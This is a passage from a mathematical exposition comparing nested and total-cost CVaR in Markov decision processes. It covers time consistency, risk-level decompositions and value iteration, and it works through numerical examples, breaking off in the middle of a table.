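$$\Xi = \xi_1\,\xi_2\cdots\xi_H, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi_t \mid \text{first } t-1 \text{ transitions}] = 1.$$

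(If $M_{t-1} = 0$, the adversary has ruled out that path, and we can set $\xi_t = 1$.) Every density on trajectories is thus a product of one-step densities, and every such product is a density on trajectories. The two versions of CVaR put the cap in different places:

$$\text{nested: } \xi_t \le \tfrac1\alpha \text{ for every } t, \qquad\quad \text{total-cost: } \xi_1\,\xi_2\cdots\xi_H \le \tfrac1\alpha.$$

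Under nested CVaR, the product of the adversary's reweighting factors over $H$ steps can reach $(1/\alpha)^H$. Under total-cost CVaR, the product is at most $1/\alpha$, so an adversary who reaches that limit in the first few transitions cannot reweight the rest.

Suppose a trip has ten independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The nested adversary can multiply the probability of a cost by 10 at every step, which makes each cost certain. The nested CVaR is therefore 10, the total when all ten steps incur a cost, although the original probability of that is one in ten billion.

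The total-cost CVaR is the mean over the worst tenth of trips. Trips with three or more costs have probability 0.070, and trips with two costs make up the remaining 0.030. This gives a CVaR of about 2.85, against a plain mean of 1. The adversary in this case raises the probability of a cost at each step from 0.1 to 0.285, on average over the reweighted trips. With a hundred steps instead of ten, the mean is 10, the total-cost CVaR is 15.5 and the nested CVaR is 100. Only the total-cost measure accounts for the tendency of good and bad luck to cancel over a long trip.

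The nested number also depends on how often the planner assesses the risk. If the planner applies CVaR to blocks of steps, the same ten-step trip gets these values:

| Steps in each block | Nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 2.85 |

An engineer who splits each time step of a model in two should therefore expect a different risk value for the same $\alpha$, even though the robot has not changed.

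Nesting does not always make the measure more cautious, even for CVaR. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) show this in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* and report that practitioners often believe the opposite. For example, a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. The first costs 100 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise, and the second always costs 50. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR of either corridor is 50, so the nested CVaR is 50. The worst half of all trips consists of the trips that cost 100 (probability 0.125) and most of the trips through the second corridor (0.375), which gives a total-cost CVaR of 62.5.

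The total-cost adversary halves the probability of the first corridor and then multiplies the probability of a crash there by 4. CVaR of the total cost allows this because it caps the product of the factors at 2, but nested CVaR caps each factor at 2, so it rules out the 4. A low factor early on therefore allows a higher one later only under total-cost CVaR.

### A plan that its own maker abandons

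In the corridor example, the CVaR is 50 once the corridor is known, whichever one it is, but 62.5 when calculated before the robot sets out. Mismatches like this can change decisions.

Suppose a fair coin sends the robot to state B, where it must pay 100, or to state A. In state A it can pay 10 for certain or take a gamble that costs 50 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Let $\alpha = 0.6$. Judged from the start, the two plans have total-cost CVaRs of

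$$\text{pay 10: } \frac{0.5\cdot100 + 0.1\cdot10}{0.6} = 85, \qquad \text{gamble: } \frac{0.5\cdot100+0.05\cdot50+0.05\cdot 0}{0.6} = 87.5,$$

so the planner decides to pay. If the robot then arrives in A and the planner applies CVaR at 0.6 again to what lies ahead, the gamble has a risk of $0.1\cdot50/0.6 = 8.33$, against 10 for paying. The planner now wants to gamble.

From the start, state B fills 0.5 of the worst 0.6, which leaves room for 0.1 from state A. This is a fifth of A's probability, so the original plan judges A by its worst 20%, where the gamble costs 25 on average. On arrival, a fresh CVaR looks at the worst 60% of A, and most of the additional outcomes are ones in which the gamble costs nothing. (Keeping track of the level that the original plan implies is the idea behind the risk-level recursion for total-cost CVaR.)

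A planner who minimises nested CVaR intends from the start to gamble in A, because the nested risk is 84.7 for gambling and 85 for paying. The planner still gambles on reaching A, but the plan's total-cost CVaR is 87.5, which isn't the lowest available.

*When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives an example that is harder to dismiss as a harmless change of mind. A traveller can drive to junction 1 or junction 2, each 10 minutes away, and learns on arrival whether traffic is normal (probability 0.8) or busy. From junction 1, the rest of the trip takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. From junction 2, it takes 60 minutes in normal traffic, and in busy traffic 70 minutes with probability 0.8 or 150 with probability 0.2. A road from junction 2 to junction 1 takes 5 minutes.

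The traveller uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. Driving straight to junction 1 and on to the destination has a CVaR of 120 minutes. The best plan at the outset is to go to junction 2 and, if traffic is busy, carry on from there, which has a CVaR of 96. But at junction 2 in busy traffic, carrying on has a CVaR of 150 minutes, while going over to junction 1 takes 115 for certain. In normal traffic, going over to junction 1 is also quicker, at 55 minutes against 60. A traveller who replans with the same measure therefore always drives to junction 2, then to junction 1, then to the destination. This takes 5 minutes longer than driving straight to junction 1, whatever the traffic.

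Constraints can have the same effect. A traveller who minimises the mean travel time, subject to a variance of at most 360 squared minutes, makes a similar plan and ends up on the same detour. Osogami and Morimura prove that replanning is safe if, roughly, a constraint that holds now can never be violated later, as with a limit on the longest possible travel time.

### Consistent with what?

Under Bellman's principle, a plan that is optimal at the start should remain optimal later. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2019), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, point out that this is vague until we specify how to judge optimality later. They define time consistency relative to a family of criteria, one for each stage. A policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and its remainder is optimal at every later stage under that stage's criterion, given what has happened so far.

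In the coin example, paying 10 is inconsistent if the planner applies CVaR at 0.6 in state A, and consistent if the planner applies CVaR at 0.2 there. For almost any policy, Shapiro and Li construct later criteria that make it consistent, provided that no other policy is better in every outcome. Their criteria include only the next states in which the policy costs no more than the alternative. In state A, someone who wants to justify paying 10 would consider only the cases in which the gamble costs 50. Considering only the cases in which the gamble costs nothing would justify gambling in the same way. Shapiro and Li note that these criteria depend on the policy and aren't law-invariant. So consistency restricts the choice of policy only if we choose the later criteria on independent grounds, and the natural choice is to use the same measure at every stage.

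Even with nested risk, a plan that is optimal at the start can include an action that is not optimal later. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the worst 40% of outcomes in the coin example all lie in state B, so both plans have a risk of 100 and gambling in A is optimal from the start. On arrival in A, however, the gamble has a CVaR of 12.5, so the planner would prefer the cost of 10. This happens because CVaR is not strictly monotone, meaning that a higher cost among the good outcomes doesn't raise it. The policy found by backward induction avoids this problem because it takes the best action in every state, including those that don't affect the risk at the start.

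### Which measures can have both properties?

We want a risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the total cost and gives consistent plans. By Ruszczyński's theorem, a consistent measure that meets three further conditions must be nested. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019) shows that one condition is enough: two futures with the same risk at the next step must also have the same risk now when added to the same past.

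Their counterexample for CVaR has four equally likely outcomes, and the first step reveals whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last two. Compare the costs $(3,3,2,1)$ and $(1,3,2,2)$ at $\alpha = 0.5$. After the first step, both have a CVaR of 3 if the outcome is one of the first two and 2 otherwise, but the total-cost CVaR is 3 for the first list and 2.5 for the second. So no formula can recover the total-cost CVaR from the next-step CVaRs alone.

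Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that almost all other measures fail as well. Their theorem concerns a family of measures $\rho_t$, one for each time, under these assumptions:

- The process runs in discrete time without end, each step brings a fresh random draw from a continuous range, and the costs are bounded.
- Each $\rho_t$ is monotone, gives zero cost zero risk, and treats costs that are known by time $t$ as constants to be added.
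- The measure at the start, $\rho_0$, is law-invariant.
- The family is time consistent, in the sense that $\rho_0(Z) = \rho_0(\rho_t(Z))$ for every $t$.
- A cost that is positive on some event of positive probability, and zero otherwise, has positive risk. Kupper and Schachermayer call this relevance.

The only such families are the entropic ones. In terms of costs,

$$\rho_t(Z) = \tfrac1\theta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z} \mid \text{first } t \text{ steps}\big],$$

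where $\theta = 0$ stands for the mean and $\theta = \infty$ for the worst case. Negative values of $\theta$ describe someone who likes risk. If the measure must also be convex, $\theta$ is at least 0. If it must be coherent, only the mean and the worst case remain, because for any other $\theta$ the risk doesn't scale with the costs.

The entropic measure is consistent because the logarithm at the end of one stage cancels the exponential at the start of the next, which leaves an ordinary average taken in stages. Kupper and Schachermayer begin their proof of the converse by observing that a fresh coin toss must have the same risk whatever happened before it. Otherwise, placing the toss after one or the other of two equally likely pasts would give two costs with the same distribution but different risks.

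Now take a toss that raises or lowers the cost by a small $\varepsilon$, and subtract the risk of the toss, so that each step has zero risk. Repeating such steps gives a random walk. By consistency, a walk that starts at $x$ and stops by some rule within a fixed number of steps has risk $x$. If $\theta$ is chosen so that the entropic measure gives the single toss the same risk, that measure also gives the stopped walk risk $x$. To approximate a cost with two possible values, start the walk between them and stop it when it comes close to either. Repeating this along a tree approximates any bounded cost as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the two measures agree on all bounded costs.

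It follows that the risks of independent costs must add up. In the ten-step example, the entropic measure at $\theta = 1$ gives 1.59, both for the total and step by step. CVaR gives 1 for each step but 2.85, not 10, for the total. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so discounting changes its effective risk aversion. A planner who minimises the entropic risk of a discounted total is consistent, but applies $\theta\gamma^t$ instead of $\theta$ to the undiscounted costs of step $t$, and so becomes less cautious over time.

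Finite decision processes mostly face the same restriction, even though they lack continuous random draws. Shapiro (2012), in *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures*, works with finite trees of outcomes and shows that composing law-invariant coherent measures gives a law-invariant result only for the mean and the worst case. Kupper and Schachermayer also mention a similar result by Delbaen for coherent measures in continuous time. Law invariance imposes no constraint on a single tree in which no two sets of paths are equally likely, as with the three outcomes of the robot's shortcut. The theorems therefore matter to someone who wants one measure for many different problems.

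*Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) describes this as a conflict between time consistency and desirable classical properties of risk measures. Total-cost CVaR is not time consistent, the entropic measure is not coherent, and nested CVaR is not law invariant.

Nested CVaR also depends on when information arrives. Suppose a disaster that costs 100 has a probability of 0.01. If it strikes without warning, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10. Now suppose a warning comes first, with probability 0.1, and the disaster follows a warning with probability 0.1. The distribution of the total cost is the same, but the nested CVaR is 100, because the adversary can make both events certain. A planner who minimises nested CVaR would therefore accept an extra cost of up to 90 to avoid a warning they couldn't act on.

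A weaker requirement allows more risk measures. According to Kupper and Schachermayer, Weber showed that one form of it leads to shortfall risk measures, which find the smallest amount to subtract from a cost so that an average of weighted losses is acceptable. The expectile, which a program can learn from single transitions, is one of these. At its value $y$, the weighted excess of the cost above $y$ equals, on average, the weighted shortfall below $y$. Suppose the expectile at the next step will be at most $b$ in every state. Then the average weighted excess above $b$ is no larger than the average weighted shortfall below $b$ in any state. The same holds when averaging over the states, so today's expectile is also at most $b$. The same reasoning applies to lower bounds. The expectile of a total cost therefore always lies between the lowest and highest values it can have at the next step,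 unlike the CVaR in the corridor example. However, its ranking of two uncertain plans can still change from one step to the next.

### How far apart can the two be?

Choosing a total-cost measure from past decisions or data is often easier than specifying a one-step measure for every state. Iancu and colleagues therefore ask how well a nested measure can approximate a given total-cost measure.

Let the nested measure use CVaR at levels $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_H$, and let the total-cost measure use level $\alpha$. For every non-negative cost,

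$$\text{nested CVaR} \le \max\Big\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_H}\Big\}\cdot \text{total-cost CVaR}.$$

To see why, take any density that the nested adversary can use, which is at most $1/(\alpha_1\cdots\alpha_H)$. If the fraction in the formula is above 1, dividing the density by it gives a function that is at most $1/\alpha$ but has a mean below 1. This function can be raised to a mean of 1 without exceeding $1/\alpha$, and doing so cannot lower the expected value of a non-negative cost. The costs must be non-negative because adding a constant to every cost changes the ratio of the two risks.

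If all levels equal $\alpha$, the factor is $(1/\alpha)^{H-1}$. For ten steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ this is a billion, although the ratio in the ten-step example is only 3.5. The ratio does reach the bound if the trip costs 1 only when all ten steps go wrong, because the nested CVaR is then 1 and the total-cost CVaR is $10^{-9}$. A planner whose costs build up gradually is in much less danger of overstating the risk than one concerned with a single rare chain of events.

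The formula also shows how to make a nested measure that never exceeds the total-cost CVaR. The product of the one-step levels must be at least $\alpha$. For the ten-step trip, using a level of $0.1^{1/10} \approx 0.79$ at every step gives a nested risk of 1.26. Using the level 0.1 at the first step and the plain mean afterwards gives 1.9. Both are below the total-cost CVaR of 2.85.

Staying above the total-cost measure leaves a much larger gap. Taking every one-step distribution that occurs in some model in the total-cost envelope, and letting the adversary recombine them freely, gives the smallest rectangular set containing the envelope. Iancu and colleagues prove that the risk measure defined by this set is the lowest coherent, time-consistent measure that stays above the original.

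A coin lands heads with an unknown probability of either 0.4 or 0.6. It is tossed twice, and the cost is 100 if the two results differ. If an adversary must choose the probability once, before the first toss, the expected cost is $100\cdot2\cdot0.4\cdot0.6 = 48$ for either choice, so the cost looks better than paying 50 for certain. After the first toss, whatever its result, the worst expected cost is 60, so paying 50 looks better. The recombined measure allows the adversary to choose again at each toss and gives 60 from the start, which removes the contradiction.

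For CVaR the recombined measure is again a nested CVaR, with a level that depends on the probability $p$ of reaching the current point in the tree:

- If $p \le 1-\alpha$, it uses the worst case.
- Otherwise, it uses CVaR at level $(p - 1 + \alpha)/p$.

The reason is that the rest of the tree has probability $1-p$, which the adversary can raise to at most $(1-p)/\alpha$. If this is 1 or more, the adversary can leave almost no probability for the current point and distribute that little in any way. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the result is the worst case at every point except those that the process reaches with a probability above 0.9. In the corridor example, the recombined measure gives 100, while the total-cost CVaR is 62.5. Someone who needs a time-consistent number that never understates the total-cost CVaR will usually end up with plain worst-case planning from the second step on.

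Approximating the total-cost CVaR from below looks better than approximating it from above. In two-step models where every point has the same number of equally likely branches, the worst ratio between the nested CVaR and the total-cost CVaR is always smaller for the best nested CVaR from below than for the best one from above. With $N$ branches at each point and $\alpha \le 1/N$, which Iancu and colleagues consider typical in finance, the best nested CVaR from below uses level $\sqrt\alpha$ at both steps. With more steps, the worst ratio for a measure from below is harder to compute. The algorithm they describe takes time that grows like $N^{T^2}$ for $T$ steps. For general law-invariant measures, the computation is NP-hard even with a single step, by a reduction from the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given sum.

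### The case for each

Total-cost risk is easy to explain. A manager can say that the worst 5% of trips should cost at most 200 on average, and anybody can check this against records of past trips. Iancu and colleagues add that it needs only one risk level for the whole problem, and that this is by far the most common approach in finance, where banks calculate the 1% VaR of a ten-day loss. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, prefer it because the goal is a preference about whole trajectories, and a nested criterion changes that goal to keep the Bellman equation. They call a planner who chooses a policy at the start and keeps to it "resolute".

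Their opening example doesn't quite make the case against nesting. It compares a plan that gains 20 with probability 0.99 and loses 110 otherwise with one that gains 40 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. The CVaRs of their costs at $\alpha = 0.1$ are $-7$ and 100, so the first plan is better by this measure, although its mean is worse. But each plan has only one random step, so nested CVaR gives the same numbers and the same choice. The example is an argument against looking only at the mean or the first step. The warning and the ten-step trip are better arguments against nesting.

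The objection to total-cost risk is that someone partway through a plan may have to follow it for reasons unrelated to what lies ahead. Osogami and Morimura illustrate this with two travellers who stand at the same junction with the same information and the same risk measure. One has just arrived from home and the other is starting from the junction. They face identical futures, but minimizing total-cost CVaR can still lead them to take different roads. The first traveller's road is best only because of things that could have happened but didn't, which many people find hard to defend as a reason for acting.

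Nested risk avoids the difficulty. Its plans remain optimal in every state and need no memory of the past, and its value can be interpreted as a worst-case expected cost. But a planner must choose a one-step measure for every state, and can't use the resulting value to answer questions about the distribution of total costs. Managers also told Iancu and colleagues that they expected the results to be "overly conservative", which is true in the ten-step example but not in the corridor.

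The choice between nested and total-cost risk probably depends on who can intervene. If a program carries out a fixed policy without supervision, it will keep to the plan, so it does no harm that recalculating halfway would give a different answer. If a person can override the plan at each state and has to justify each decision by what may still happen, that person is likely to abandon a plan that minimises total-cost CVaR partway through, with a result like the traveller's detour, so nested risk is the safer objective. Its user can still estimate the total-cost risk of the finished policy by simulating it and averaging the worst $\alpha$ share of the total costs.

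## Can the CVaR of the total cost be computed by carrying the risk level in the state?

A planner who applies the same CVaR level afresh in every state may abandon the original plan. The plan itself implies a different level in each state, and Pflug and Pichler (2015) show how to find these levels in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*. Fix a policy, let $Z$ be its total cost, and let $s'$ be the state after the first transition, with probability $P(s')$. Then

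$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(Z \mid s'),$$

where $\xi$ ranges over the one-step densities with $\xi(s') \le 1/\alpha$. CVaR at level 0 means the worst case, and a next state with $\xi(s') = 0$ adds nothing to the sum. Pflug and Pichler write the level as a confidence, so their $\alpha$ is 1 minus the one here.

The proof splits the trajectory density into its first factor and the rest. Take any density $\Xi \le 1/\alpha$ on whole trajectories, and let $\xi(s')$ be its mean over the trajectories that pass through $s'$. This mean is also at most $1/\alpha$. Given $s'$, the remaining factor $\Xi/\xi(s')$ is a density that never exceeds $1/(\alpha\xi(s'))$, which is exactly the cap for CVaR at level $\alpha\xi(s')$. Therefore

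$$\mathbb{E}[\Xi Z] = \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\Xi}{\xi(s')}\,Z \,\Big|\, s'\Big] \le \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(Z \mid s').$$

For the other direction, let $\xi$ be any permitted density and, in each next state $s'$, multiply $\xi(s')$ by the worst density for CVaR at level $\alpha\xi(s')$. The product has mean one and is at most $\xi(s') \cdot 1/(\alpha\xi(s')) = 1/\alpha$, so it is a permitted density for the CVaR of the total cost. The two sides are therefore equal.

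### What the level means

After several transitions, the level is $\alpha$ times the product of the factors so far. The worst density equals $1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$ share of trips and 0 on the others, apart from ties at the VaR, so $\alpha$ times the density is 1 for trips in the tail and 0 for the rest. The level at a given point is the average of these values over the trips that reach that point. It is therefore the probability that a trip which has come this far will end up among the worst $\alpha$ share of all trips.

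In the coin example at $\alpha = 0.6$, every trip through state B is among the worst 60%, so the level in B is 1. The level in state A is 0.2, at which the planner prefers the certain cost.

For the trip with ten independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.1, the level starts at 0.1. It rises to 0.285 after a costly first step and falls to 0.079 after a free one. The average, $0.1\cdot0.285 + 0.9\cdot0.079$, is still 0.1 because the density averages to one. The planner thus becomes less cautious after bad luck and more cautious after good luck, whereas nested CVaR would use 0.1 in both cases. Less caution after bad luck makes sense because a trip that has started badly is more likely to be in the tail, and the tail average includes ordinary continuations as well as terrible ones.

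Pflug and Pichler illustrate the theorem with two plans, each with four equally likely outcomes. The first step reveals whether the outcome is among the first two or the last two. Plan 1 costs 59 or 11 in the first case and 59 or 7 in the second. Plan 2 costs 52 or 28 in the first case and 60 or 0 in the second.

| | First case | Second case | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, CVaR at level 2/3 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
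| Plan 2, CVaR at level 2/3 | 46 | 45 | 49 |
| Plan 1, CVaR at adjusted levels | 39.8 | 59 | |
| Plan 2, CVaR at adjusted levels | 42.4 | 60 | |

If the risk level stays fixed at 2/3, plan 2 looks better after either outcome of the first step, yet it is worse at the start. The worst-case density for plan 1 changes the level to 5/6 after the first outcome and 1/2 after the second. At those levels plan 1 is better after both outcomes, which agrees with the ranking at the start.

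This works in general. If plan 2 has at least as much risk as plan 1 in every next state, at the levels that plan 1's worst density implies, then plan 2 has at least as much risk at the start, because this density is one of the candidates in the maximum for plan 2. But we must first find plan 1's worst density, so Pflug and Pichler say that their adjusted measures depend on the problem and cannot be fixed in advance.

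### Why CVaR is easier to split than EVaR

Pflug and Pichler extend the theorem to every law-invariant coherent measure. The adversary again picks a first factor, then any density that keeps the product inside the envelope. For CVaR, a single number in each next state, the level $\alpha\xi(s')$, determines which densities are allowed.

EVaR doesn't reduce in this way. Its limit applies to the total divergence, which is the divergence of the first transition plus the average divergence spent afterwards. The adversary can decide how to divide this budget among the next states, so the first factor doesn't determine the levels. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give the correct formula in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The adversary chooses new probabilities $q(s')$ and levels $\alpha(s')$ to maximise $\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\mathrm{EVaR}_{\alpha(s')}(Z\mid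 s')$, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} q(s')\Big[\log\frac{q(s')}{P(s')} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha(s')}\Big] \le \log\frac1\alpha.$$

Ni and Lai had earlier proposed using the CVaR levels $\alpha\xi(s')$ for EVaR too. Suppose the first step decides whether the cost is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the EVaR is 0.86, but Ni and Lai's formula gives 0.67. Their formula caps $\xi$ at $1/\alpha$ because a level can't exceed 1, but EVaR has no such cap.

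### Evaluating a fixed policy at every level

Let $V(s,y)$ be the total-cost CVaR at level $y$ of starting in state $s$ and following a policy $\pi$ that looks only at the state. Applying the decomposition at every step gives a recursion on pairs of a state and a level:

$$V(s,y) = c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \max_{\xi \le 1/y}\ \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s', y\,\xi(s')\big).$$

It is easier to work with the scaled value $W(s,y) = y\,V(s,y)$. With $z(s') = y\,\xi(s')$ for the next level, the maximisation becomes

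$$\max\Big\{\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,W(s', z(s')) \;:\; 0 \le z(s') \le 1,\ \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,z(s') = y\Big\}.$$

The adversary has a share $y$ of bad trips to distribute among the next states. If there are finitely many trajectories, $W$ is concave and piecewise linear in $y$, and its slope at $y$ is the VaR at that level. The adversary therefore does best by using the steepest segments first. This is the same procedure as filling next states in order of value, except that one next state can now have several segments.

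In the coin example, the slope in state B is 100 throughout. In state A, the slope is 10 throughout if the robot pays. If the robot gambles, the slope is 50 up to level 0.1 and 0 beyond that. Each state has probability 0.5, which halves the lengths of its segments. At the start, the plan that gambles therefore has slope 100 up to 0.5, slope 50 from there to 0.55 and slope 0 beyond that. At $y = 0.6$, this gives $W = 52.5$, against 51 for the plan that pays. Dividing by 0.6 gives the CVaRs of 87.5 and 85 found earlier.

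The two curves also show that the plans are equal at levels up to 0.5, paying is better between 0.5 and 0.75, and gambling is better above 0.75. So for a fixed policy, one pass through the recursion gives the CVaR at all levels.

Ding and Feinberg store the curves as lists of slopes and breakpoints, so they need no approximation when the horizon is finite. They also show how to track the slope instead of the risk level along a trajectory. After a cost $c$, the slope $v$ becomes $(v - c)/\gamma$, because the VaR of the total cost is $c$ plus the discounted VaR of the remaining cost. The lists can grow as long as the number of different total costs, so a long horizon usually calls for an approximation.

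### Value iteration with a level

Chow and colleagues turned the recursion into a method for choosing a policy by inserting a minimum over actions. The state is now the pair $(s,y)$, with $y$ in $(0,1]$, and the equation is

$$V(s,y) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi \le 1/y}\ \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s', y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big\}.$$

To follow the solution, the robot starts at level $\alpha$ and takes the minimising action for its current state and level. When it arrives in $s'$, it multiplies the level by the factor that the worst density assigns to $s'$.

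The right-hand side is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, for the same reason as in the nested case, so repeated substitution converges to a unique solution.

The level is continuous, though, so a program can't update every pair. Chow and colleagues solve this with a second property of the update. If $yV(s,y)$ is concave in $y$ before an update, it stays concave afterwards. Suppose the adversary's best next levels are $z_1$ when the current level is $y_1$ and $z_2$ when it is $y_2$. The adversary may then choose the average of $z_1$ and $z_2$ when the current level is the average of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and by concavity this choice yields at least the average of the two results. The same holds for weighted averages. Adding $y\,c(s,a)$ keeps the function concave because this term is linear in $y$, and the minimum of concave functions is also concave.

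Concavity makes the adversary's problem easy to solve and justifies storing $yV$ at a few levels and interpolating linearly between them. Interpolating $V$ itself works less well. For the robot's shortcut, the CVaR is 100 at level 0.1 and 40 at level 0.3, so linear interpolation gives 70 at level 0.2, where the true value is 55. The corresponding values of $yV$ are 10 and 12, which interpolate to 11, and dividing by 0.2 gives the correct 55.

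The algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each state, choose a grid of levels from 0 to 1, and start from a guess such as $V = 0$.
2. For each state, grid level and action, find the adversary's best next levels, using the interpolated $yV$. At level 0, take the worst possible next state.
3. Add the cost, keep the smallest result over the actions, and repeat until the values settle.

The positive levels are spaced by a constant ratio $\theta$, because the CVaR changes fastest at small levels. With $\theta = 1.28$, for instance, twenty levels cover the range from about 0.01 to 1. The smallest positive level must be low enough for the value there to be within $\varepsilon$ of the worst case, and the program can add lower levels during the run if it isn't. The error from the grid is then at most of order

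$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big((\theta - 1) + \varepsilon\big).$$

A straight line between two points of a concave curve lies below the curve, so the computed cost is never too high. Chow and colleagues call this estimate conservative, but underestimating a cost is optimistic. They also state the bound relative to the lowest total-cost CVaR of any policy. This relies on an optimality claim that Hau and colleagues later refuted, so the bound actually limits the distance between the computed cost and the exact solution of the equation.

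### The experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, which leaves 3,312 states. A vehicle starts on one side and has to reach a destination 48 cells away. Each move costs 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle slips to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle ends the trip and costs 40, which is twice the discounted cost of driving forever with $\gamma = 0.95$. The algorithm used a grid of 21 risk levels for each state, so every round of value iteration updated about 70,000 pairs of state and risk level.

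As $\alpha$ fell, the paths became slightly longer on average and collisions rarer. The computation took about two hours with a commercial linear-programming solver, and Chow and colleagues thought that parallel computing or sampling could shorten this considerably. Handling the segments in order of slope should also help, since a sort then replaces each linear programme.

They then tested how the policies perform when the map is wrong. Each obstacle moved to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and the vehicle kept the policy computed for the original map. They used 20 altered maps, with 20 runs on each.

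| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over 120 | 18.14 |
| $\alpha = 0.11$ | 5 | 18.88 |

The extra cost of 4% understates the length of the detour. These must be discounted costs, since even the shortest route takes 48 moves, and at this discount rate the gap corresponds to roughly ten more moves. That still seems worthwhile for a failure rate of about 1% instead of 30%. The failure counts come from simulation, so they don't depend on whether the policy is optimal. But the policy was compared only with the risk-neutral one, and it is unclear whether nested CVaR or simply a higher cost for collisions would have done as well.

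The test also goes beyond the theory, because reweighting can make a slip more likely but can't turn a free cell into an obstacle. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept a wider margin around obstacles, which helps against many errors.

### Why the method spread

The main alternative in 2015 was to add the accumulated cost to the state. Like the risk level, the accumulated cost is continuous, but its range grows with the horizon and the size of the costs. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same short grid works for every problem. A single run with the risk level in the state also seemed to give the best policy for every risk level and starting state, whereas methods that track the accumulated cost need a separate optimisation for each level.

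A third attraction was that the total-cost envelope can be read as a budget for modelling errors. At $\alpha = 0.11$ the product of the adversary's factors along a trajectory can't exceed about 9, so the adversary can triple the probability of a slip at two steps or multiply it by 9 at one step.

Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of the current and next state only, which isn't quite enough to attain the CVaR in general. Suppose two fair coins each cost 1 on tails, and $\alpha = 0.75$. The CVaR of the total is 1.33, but the adversary achieves at most 1.17 if the second factor can't depend on the first toss. The worst density makes the second toss certain to be tails if the first was heads, but leaves it fair if the first was tails. An adversary who knows the level can choose this density, since the level is 0.5 after heads and 1 after tails.

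According to Hau and colleagues, later work applied the method to safety analysis, to motion planning for automated vehicles among human drivers, and to learning when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Several of these papers repeated the claim that the method finds the best policy once the grid is fine enough.

### What holds exactly

The decomposition is correct for any fixed policy. If the policy depends only on the state, and possibly the step number, the pair $(s,y)$ is a sufficient state for the recursion, and the solution is the exact total-cost CVaR at every risk level. If the policy also uses the past, the state must record that past as well.

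Value iteration with a level generally produces policies whose actions depend on the level. Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion never overstates the total-cost CVaR of such a policy but can understate it. Hau and colleagues had already shown that the policy from Chow and colleagues' algorithm can be suboptimal no matter how fine the grid is. They suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy.

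## Why does the risk-level recursion fail when it has to choose the policy?

The risk-level recursion evaluates a fixed policy correctly. To find a good policy, value iteration also puts a minimum over actions inside the maximum over densities, and this can produce a cost that no policy achieves. Hau and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a problem that has a single decision.

### One decision is enough

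A fair coin sends the process to state $s_1$ or state $s_2$. State $s_2$ has a cost of $-10$. In $s_1$ the decision maker chooses between action 1, which costs 50 with probability 0.4 and $-100$ otherwise, and action 2, which always costs 0. The objective is the CVaR of the total cost at $\alpha = 0.5$.

With action 1, the total cost is 50 with probability 0.2, $-10$ with probability 0.5 and $-100$ with probability 0.3. With action 2, it is 0 or $-10$ with equal probability. The CVaRs are therefore

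$$\text{action 1: } \frac{0.2\cdot 50 + 0.3\cdot(-10)}{0.5} = 14, \qquad \text{action 2: } \frac{0.5\cdot 0}{0.5} = 0,$$

and action 2 is better. Choosing action 1 with probability $p$ gives a CVaR of $14p$, so randomising doesn't help.

To see what the recursion does, let $w$ be the probability of $s_1$ after the adversary's reweighting. The original probability is 0.5, so the factor is $2w$ and the level in $s_1$ is $0.5\cdot 2w = w$. The level in $s_2$ is $1-w$. The expected cost under this reweighting, with each state judged at its own level, is

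$$f_1(w) = \begin{cases} 60w - 10 & \text{if } w \le 0.4\\ 50 - 90w & \text{if } w \ge 0.4\end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_2(w) = 10w - 10$$

for action 1 and action 2. By the decomposition theorem, the maximum of each function over $w$ is the true CVaR of that action. The recursion instead takes the smaller of the two values at each $w$ and then maximises.

| Weight $w$ on $s_1$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Smaller value |
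|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.8 | −22 | −2 | −22 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
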